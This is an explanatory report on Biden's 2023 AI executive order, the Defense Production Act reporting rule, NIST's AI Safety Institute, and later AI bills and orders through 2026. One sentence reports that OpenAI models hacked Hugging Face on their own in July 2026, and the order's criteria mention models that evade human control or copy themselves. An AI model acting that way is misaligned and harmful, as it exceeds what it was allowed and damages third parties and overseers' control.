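# Mohar Chatterjee's reporting on Biden's AI executive order and the federal agencies that carried it out

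## The reporter, the order and the agencies

Mohar Chatterjee is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence policy for Politico, the Washington news organization, from June 2022 to October 2025. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the most comprehensive federal action on AI in those years, on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In between, dozens of federal bodies worked through a long list of tasks with deadlines. Much of the debate over this work concerned whether the government may compel AI developers to report on their models, what a new AI Safety Institute should do, and how agencies should use AI themselves.

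### Chatterjee's beat

Chatterjee holds bachelor's degrees in mechanical engineering and business economics from the California Institute of Technology, and master's degrees in journalism and computer science from Columbia. She was a fellow at Politico for about a year before it hired her to cover technology and AI, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism.

In her CV, Chatterjee calls herself Politico's national AI correspondent and lists her sources as lobbyists, labor unions, digital rights activists, key political offices, and current and former White House staff. Most of those groups wanted something from Biden's order or were involved in it. The highlights she chose do not mention the order. They are a story on how Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set off an exodus of technologists from the Pentagon, an investigation of the market for AI clones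 of living psychologists, and a feature and ten-part podcast on how the war in Ukraine disrupted cybercrime in Eastern Europe.

Few of Chatterjee's articles on the order are open to readers. Two podcast episodes credited to her touch on the agencies' work, but only short summaries of them are available. In Politico's *How AI is changing Homeland Security from the inside out*, she interviewed Eric Hysen, the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security. In Politico's *The future of AI warfare*, she questioned the Pentagon's AI chief, Radha Plumb, about an overhaul of the Defense Department's systems, competition with China and the ethics of AI in battle. The Benton Institute's *Mohar Chatterjee* page has the opening lines of two pieces on AI in the 2024 campaign, neither of them about the order. The news site AllSides reprints the first paragraphs of Politico's *Conservatives prepare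 attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) without a byline, so she may not have written them. This material shows whom she questioned and on what subjects, but it is too limited to judge how she covered the order. An account of the events themselves has to rely on official documents and other newsrooms.

### What a president can order

An executive order is a written directive by which a president shapes policy, mostly by instructing officials who work for him. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute grants a general power to issue them. The power is still an accepted part of the presidency. *Executive Orders*, a second Congressional Research Service report also titled that way, explains that an order has the force of law only where the president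 acts on a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated.

Biden could tell the Secretary of Commerce to produce guidelines, but he needed a statute to demand information from private companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Critics were attacking that choice within three months. Biden also could not appropriate money, so the Energy Department had to carry out its plan for testing AI models only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Biden encouraged them to act but set them no deadlines.

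An order is also easy to undo. Congress, a court or a later president can void one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example in which George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order on the same policy in January 2009.

Biden relied on an executive order, despite its fragility, mainly because Congress had no broad AI bill ready. According to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lawmakers could not agree, so the administration fell back on executive powers and left understaffed agencies to carry out its plans. In September 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, said that work on an order was under way, and The Washington Times (2023) reported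 that the administration meant to make AI rules whether or not Congress passed any laws. Until then the administration had relied on softer tools, including a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" from 2022 and voluntary commitments by AI companies.

Trump had signed an earlier executive order on AI in 2019, but only one department, Health and Human Services, put in place an AI policy in line with it, according to Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Kaushik said that Trump's order had lacked concerted support from senior officials, whereas Biden's had backing "from the very top". Biden also set up a White House AI Council, under his deputy chief of staff for policy, to keep the agencies on schedule.

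### The leaked draft

A draft of the order leaked on October 27, 2023, three days before the signing. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* described a copy dated October 23 that ran to more than 100 pages. The article led with the draft's measures against discrimination. Agencies would have to do more to counter algorithmic bias, the Labor Department would publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department would explain when tenant-screening software might violate fair housing law. The draft would also make immigration easier for AI experts, possibly by overhauling the H-1B visa for skilled workers. Dozens of organizations had been pressing the White House to make the AI Bill of Rights binding on the government's own use of AI, and the draft gave them their first chance to see how much they had achieved.

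Much of what Axios described survived in the signed order, including the passage it quoted on "careful oversight" and "rigorous regulation," which appears in the principle on equity and civil rights. Axios also reported that models above a certain amount of computing power "would be considered malicious" until the Commerce Department settled on technical criteria. The signed wording is milder, since such a model counts as having capabilities that someone could use for malicious cyber activity, and the clause determines when American cloud companies must report a foreign customer. Either the wording changed in the last week or, more likely, Axios compressed it.

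### What the agencies had to do

The order has thirteen sections. The first three set out its purpose, principles and definitions, the next eight assign tasks to federal entities, and the last two cover implementation and legal boilerplate. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The section on safety and security alone has 27 requirements.

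Commerce got the most contested task. Within 90 days it had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Biden Administration defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that works across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or escaping human control through deception. Models with safeguards were still covered. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for harmful or dangerous behavior in a system.

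Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report. A cluster with that capacity, running continuously at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to train a model up to the general threshold. No model had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order.

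The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards and does not regulate, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how they may buy and use technology, had 150 days to write guidelines for the government's own AI, including the appointment of a chief AI officer in each agency. The law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* (2023) sorts the remaining assignments by department, and the table lists some of them.

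| Days after signing | Date | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 29, 2023 | Technology Modernization Board | Consider giving AI projects priority for modernization money |
| 60 | December 29, 2023 | OMB | Convene a council on agencies' use of AI |
| 90 | January 28, 2024 | Commerce | Require reports from AI developers and cluster owners; propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies |
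| 90 | January 28, 2024 | National Science Foundation | Start a pilot that shares computing power and data with researchers |
| 120 | February 27, 2024 | Patent and Trademark Office | Publish guidance on the use of AI in inventions |
| 150 | March 28, 2024 | OMB | Issue guidance on agencies' use of AI |
| 150 | March 28, 2024 | Treasury | Publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance |
| 180 | April 27, 2024 | Homeland Security | Assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
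| 240 | June 26, 2024 | Commerce | Report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content |
| 270 | July 26, 2024 | NIST | Publish guidelines on safe development and red-teaming |
| 270 | July 26, 2024 | Energy | Plan tools for testing whether models can produce nuclear, biological or other threats |
| 365 | October 29, 2024 | Labor | Publish guidance for contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring |

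Most of the order's deadlines fell at least a week before the 2024 presidential election. Some tasks were due later because they depended on earlier ones. For instance, guidance on AI-generated content was due 180 days after Commerce's report on the subject, and OMB then had another 180 days after that guidance to complete its own task. A delay in an early task would push back the tasks that depended on it.

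### The first two weeks

Some early reviews were positive. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023) gathered favorable comments from experts on the day of the signing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, liked the emphasis on testing. A week later, Williams (2023), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *Summary*, welcomed the link between AI and privacy, including a requirement that agencies review the personal data they get from brokers.

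Industry groups had objected within hours. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that "red tape" could stall American innovation and help China, and argued that existing laws dealt with many of the concerns. The Washington Times (2023) reported on signing day that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw voluntary guidelines turning into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". Thierer's charge has some merit. NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks was voluntary, but Homeland Security had 180 days to work it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. But the mandate would have applied to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, not to everyone who builds AI, so it was much narrower than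 Thierer's phrase implies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had a more mixed reaction. It welcomed the order as a chance to set a global standard for AI safety. But its senior vice president, Jordan Crenshaw, worried that agencies might issue as many as 90 requests for public comment, many with short deadlines, and that businesses could miss the ones that mattered to them. He also feared that the Federal Trade Commission and two financial regulators would use the order as a pretext to exceed their authority.

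Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* reported both Crenshaw's fears and the opposite complaint. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thought agencies might do "the bare minimum" and leave the order "toothless" while biased systems continued to deprive people of homes and jobs. Both concerns arose because the order left a great deal to the discretion of agencies, and nobody could tell in November 2023 how they would use it. Henshall found experts just as divided over what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous.

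Kaushik estimated that NIST would have to double its team of AI experts to 40 people, and would need about $10 million just to set up the AI Safety Institute that Vice President Kamala Harris had recently announced. "They don't have that money yet," Kaushik told Roll Call. The $10 million was well under one percent of the $1.65 billion that Congress had given NIST for fiscal 2023, but the agency was also short of money for other needs. The National Academies had found in a study earlier that year that many of its laboratories were in poor repair, and it could not match the salaries that AI companies paid. More money would have to come from Congress, where Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said an AI bill was months away.

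### From signing to revocation

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs the order.
- November 2023: Harris announces the AI Safety Institute, to be part of NIST, during a summit in Britain.
- January 26, 2024: Politico reports that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists are attacking the use of the Defense Production Act, two days before the duty to report falls due.
- March 28, 2024: OMB issues its guidance to agencies, exactly on the deadline.
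- August 2024: the AI Safety Institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, as NIST announced.
- September 2024: Commerce proposes a rule that would make reporting by developers and cluster owners a regular obligation.
- October 24, 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI. Under the order, officials had until July 26 to submit a proposed text.
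- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the order within hours of taking office.

The revocation surprised few people. A week earlier, the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* had said that the order might not last long under a president who had promised less regulation, though Trump's alliance with Musk made the outcome harder to predict. Several tasks were still unfinished. According to Harris and Jaikaran's timetable, agencies had until January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation, to finish security reviews of government data that could help someone build weapons. The National Science Foundation had until April to establish four new AI research institutes, and OMB had until June to tell agencies how to label their digital content.

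On January 23 Trump signed a replacement order that aimed for American dominance in AI and directed officials to revise or rescind policies that stood in the way of that goal. The government remained interested in examining the most powerful models under Trump. In June 2026 he signed an order under which companies could begin giving the administration access to such models a month before release, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' summary, *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*.

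## Can the government make AI developers report?

The lobbyists, Republicans and activists who attacked Biden's order in January 2024 specifically wanted to stop the Commerce Department from demanding information about AI projects that use immense computing power, Politico reported. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that "There's not a national emergency" on AI, and that regulating it was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for in the first place." Rounds had worked closely with Schumer on drafting AI legislation, so he was not against legislating on AI.

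Republicans had been complaining for weeks about Biden's use of the Act. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) covered a December hearing at which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent. She said he had invoked the Act against AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for making semiconductors.

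### What companies had to report

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president require reports and records from "any person". An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Whether a developer had to report depended mainly on whether training its model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common estimate of that number is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

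- A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is roughly a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have to report it.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold.

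BIS later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a developer could count the pair as one, the total for the second model would be only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer would not have to report it.

A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it will have to report. However, computing power is only a proxy for danger. The order defined dual-use foundation models by what they could do, but the threshold would cover a large harmless model and not a small dangerous one.

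Owners had to report a computing cluster if it had a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and its machines were in a single data center, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. They had to disclose where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

Until NIST issued its guidelines on red-teaming, Biden's executive order required developers to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

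On January 26, the day Politico's article appeared, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was also looking to Congress for legislation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the major developers and computing providers had sent their first answers by September, so the duty took effect at least once. The public cannot see what the companies wrote, because section 705 protects answers that a company asks to keep confidential.

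### The September 2024 rule

On September 9, 2024, BIS proposed to turn this one-off survey into a standing obligation. The Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of regulations, has the full text. The process would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it has a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a large new cluster, under way or planned for the next six months.
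2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to fix them. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. Under that condition, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked sites. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data, which have a lower threshold.

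The burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The penalty for willfully refusing to answer was a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Companies had more reason to worry about the questions, which would cover the topics in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them. BIS could therefore ask about nearly anything relevant to a model's safety or to national security. Bullock (2024) thought this flexibility was much of the rule's value, writing in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. Companies were already sharing some safety information voluntarily, but they decided what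 to share and when.

Bullock also reviewed the public comments. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, some changes to definitions, and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that would not have had to report anything, did object. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that presidents should not use outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production.

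### The national-security case

BIS based its argument on the military's need for AI. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, and makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise. Dual-use foundation models might do all this better, and other countries were working to build them into their defenses. American suppliers would need them too, so BIS argued that the government had to know how many companies were developing such models and whether to encourage more.

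The government also had to know whether the models were reliable. A weapon that contains an unpredictable model could kill people by accident, and an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Adversaries might also use American models to develop their own weapons. Officials could prepare for that only if developers reported the dangerous capabilities they had found.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the bureau, presented the rule as an extension of its long history of surveying the industries that supply the military. The bureau had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

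Democrats in Congress offered a more political defense at a House hearing on March 21, 2024. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Gerald Connolly of Virginia said that Biden had done what Congress ought to do but would not. Connolly said that Congress had passed 31 laws that session and that half of them named post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness the Democrats invited, agreed that Biden had invoked the Act because Congress had not acted. Congress's inaction explains why Biden was in a hurry, but the administration's legal case still depended on the 1950 law.

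### The critics' case

Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, put the emergency argument most clearly. She said the Act gives presidents extraordinary powers for wars and national emergencies, and the country was not at war. Even if AI were an emergency, she argued, it would not be temporary, so the new powers had "no logical sunset."

A month earlier, the attorneys general of 20 states had written to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led the group and summarized its argument in a press release. They argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology. They thought mandatory reporting would make the federal government a gatekeeper, and feared that officials would use the requirement to suppress whatever they considered "disinformation."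 They wanted the administration to work with Congress and the states instead.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, developed the production argument at the hearing. He argued that the Act exists to protect the country's ability to supply what it needs for defense, and that nothing threatened the supply of AI because American companies led the world in it. Even if something had, he argued, making companies fill in reports would not produce any more AI. His most basic objection was that a president cannot use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time. In his written statement, *Chilson Testimony* (2024), he accepted that much of the order was lawful, especially the parts on the government's own use of AI.

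Chilson also said the order offered "no limiting principle." If AI's importance to defense justifies continuous reporting, the same reasoning would apply to quantum computing or biotechnology. This is a serious problem for the administration's case, because BIS's reasons would fit almost any technology the military might want to buy.

Mace also raised a security objection, citing John Villasenor of Brookings, who had warned that a government record of the country's AI computing infrastructure would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. BIS seems to have taken the risk seriously, since it asked the public how to collect and store the data.

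Some of the criticism was exaggerated. Mace said companies would have to hand over their secrets "on a daily basis," but BIS later proposed quarterly notices. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the committee companies would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government, but the order asked developers for test results and did not have the government run the tests.

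### What the law allows

The statute's text gives the emergency argument little support. *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the part of the U.S. Code where section 705 now appears, lets a president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. The section does not mention war or emergency. President George H.W. Bush complained in 1992 that using it in peacetime to collect data from American companies would be intrusive. In 2003, instead of restricting the section to emergencies, Congress added a sentence that expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

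A 2026 bill also suggests that the Act does not already require an emergency. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the proposal, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0. It would let presidents put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders only during declared emergencies and disasters. The bill would hardly need to add that condition if the Act already had it, and it does not add it to section 705.

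Mace was half right that the reporting requirement had no end date. Neither Biden's order nor the proposed rule set one, but the Act itself expires unless Congress renews it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. Section 705 is not among the few provisions exempt from expiry. As of August 2026, the Act was due to expire on September 30 of that year. But Congress has renewed it many times since 1950, so the expiry date serves more as a regular chance to object than as a real end to the law.

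The production argument is harder to answer. Information a president demands must serve the purposes of the Act, and a test of whether a model can copy itself seems far from the supply of military goods. The administration's best reply was that Congress has gradually widened the Act's definition of national defense beyond the military, a history Nicastro traces in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The definition now includes homeland security, energy production and space. Presidents of both parties have used the Act broadly, for instance to supply California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Nicastro treats the wider definition as the work of Congress, while Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for Cato, argues that a wartime law has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. Grabow may be right that this is bad policy, but that is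 a weak reason to call the rule illegal, because Congress wrote the definition.

Bullock concluded that critics could reasonably call the rule unwise but would struggle to show that it was unlawful. Earlier surveys under section 705 had mostly been one-time studies of an industry. This one had no end, which was new, but Bullock found nothing in the Act that ruled out a continuous survey. That is probably correct, but the section also requires officials to define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before they start. A company could have argued that the rule didn't meet this requirement because its questions were not limited to any list.

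Bullock also thought a lawsuit unlikely, because it would probably have to come from one of the companies that had to report, and none of them seemed interested. Their lack of interest is little evidence of whether the requirement was legal. Trump revoked the order before a court could settle that question.

### After the revocation

Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Two months later, Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the instruction behind both the survey and the rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could again try to use it to require reports.

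Trump returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. He called off a signing ceremony on May 21 because he thought the text might make the United States lose its lead over China. He then signed an order without a ceremony on June 2, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

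*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) avoids the legal dispute by making participation voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks rather than the computing power behind them. The order also specifies that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. In one respect Trump asked for more than Biden had, because the government could examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

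Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of Cato called it a step in the right direction, but worried that the security agency director's broad discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also welcomed the order, but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that the framework was formally voluntary but had extensive government machinery behind it.

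The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On June 12 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies then told Politico this improvised approach was doing more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. One executive called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime." Chatterjee had left Politico by then.

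The executives' comparison is plausible, although they were anonymous and were comparing restrictions that were costing them money with rules that had never taken full effect. Biden's reporting rule would have taken a large developer a few hundred hours a year and given officials no power to delay a launch. Saif Khan, a former Commerce adviser under Biden, blamed the trouble on a lack of preparation, since the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired experts to assess them. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the administration's concerns were legitimate but that it was probably overreacting. On June 26 the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, while Fable 5 stayed blocked.

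### The bills in Congress

Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, told Politico that the industry wanted a formal process, by executive order or by law. Congress was by then considering several bills. A House bill of June 25 was the closest to Biden's reporting duty. It would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). If it passed, the government could require these reports without having to interpret a Korean War law broadly enough to cover AI.

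In July, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The accident led to tougher proposals. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a July 23 bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill had sponsors from both parties and would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and was pushing for a committee to take it up in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

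In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers also disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Biden's order had not mentioned this. The 2023 threshold measures how much computation goes into a model, not how much of the research AI did.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reviewed three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of gatekeeping the attorneys general accused Biden of in 2024. None of the three was law as of December 4, 2026.

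## What should NIST's AI Safety Institute do?

The reporting duty would have given officials a developer's own account of its model. Checking that account requires people who can test the model themselves, and the Biden administration gave this job to NIST. The week Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would lead an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models. The institute would also develop standards for testing AI and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study new risks.

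Almost everyone in the debate that followed wanted NIST to do some work on AI. They disagreed about whether it should test particular companies' models or only develop methods for testing them, whether companies should be free to refuse testing, and how much money and staff the work needed.

### Why a standards agency

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and is known mostly for its work in the physical sciences. But its scientists have also worked on speech recognition since the 1990s, and they studied bias in facial recognition before police forces used the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Elham Tabassi, its chief AI adviser, led work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Quartz's *Insider Q&A* describes as groundwork for Biden's order.

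Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had been one of the driving forces behind the order at the White House. She made the case for the institute in an interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Existing regulators could already deal with particular uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions. One reason she gave for not making the institute a regulator was that the large models behind those uses were changing so fast that it had to be able to revise its advice quickly. She also wanted research, testing and guidance in one place, because nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best and the staff would have to learn from their own tests as they wrote the advice.

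Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why companies could not do this themselves, since customers prefer safe products. Kelly agreed that companies had a reason to care about safety, but said the government had expertise they lacked. Defense and intelligence officials understand cyberattacks, for example, and several departments have specialists in biological threats. Laboratories and nonprofits were also producing competing standards, and she thought companies needed a single "gold standard."

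Commerce Secretary Raimondo made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. In February 2024, NIST set up a consortium to advise the institute. By July the consortium had 280 members, including AI developers, universities, and health care and financial companies. That month the institute published voluntary draft guidelines for developers on preventing people from misusing their models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices.

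### Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

A month later the institute got a way to test the newest models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, dated August 29, 2024. Each set terms for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release.

Early access matters because a company can still fix a dangerous model before the public gets it. Access after release lets testers examine the version that people use. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

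The institute could warn a company such as OpenAI that a model was dangerous, but it could not stop the company from releasing it. It also depended on companies volunteering to help with its guidelines. Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

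Whether this was enough depends largely on how far companies' own interests lead them to make their models safe. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that selling untrustworthy models without adequate review would scare customers away, but also that governments have to ensure companies have the right financial incentives. The second point is more important, because the people who pay for a chatbot are mostly not the people who would suffer if someone else used it to make a weapon. Customers may well abandon an unreliable product, but ordinary competition gives a company too little reason to prevent that kind of misuse. This is the best argument for binding tests, which NIST could not have imposed without a new law.

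### The coalition behind the institute

The voluntary approach won the institute an unusually broad set of supporters. In April 2024, more than 80 groups signed a letter asking Congress for the full $48 million NIST had requested for its AI work in fiscal 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped organize the letter. They also objected to cuts in the latest federal budget. The signers included OpenAI, Amazon, Mastercard, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

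In July, 50 groups made a business case to Congress for writing the institute into law, according to a second announcement by the Federation of American Scientists (2024). They said many companies were holding back from using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and those outside the technology industry could not afford to design their own tests. If NIST produced tests that everyone accepted, these companies would have less to fear. The groups presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, since the agency had a long record of working with business.

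Senator Rounds, who had opposed using the Defense Production Act to make developers report, supported NIST's work. He told Bloomberg Government that it might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across the government. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, saw relative consensus in the Senate that NIST's role was important. But Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican about to chair the Senate's commerce and science committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order.

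Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said many Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship by big tech companies. He still thought a Republican administration would find it easier than a Democratic one to work on major AI risks.

### Doubts about the science and about neutrality

Some of NIST's supporters also had doubts. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to question the quality of AI safety research and ask how the agency would choose whom to fund. Their concern was reasonable, because people rely on NIST's measurements being repeatable, and a government test based on weak research would make that research look more solid than it was. Kelly said that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs. NIST therefore had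 reason to fund better research and to be slow to call any test a standard.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (2024), Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that companies and campaigners accept NIST's work because it stays out of their disputes. If NIST began judging particular AI systems, everyone with a stake in the verdict would have a reason to put political pressure on it. Once people suspected that the pressure worked, they might also trust NIST's other measurements less.

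McBride thought the damage had already begun. He cited press reports that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The reports relied on anonymous sources, so they are weak evidence of a staff revolt. McBride did not want to close the institute, and thought NIST was probably a good home for it.

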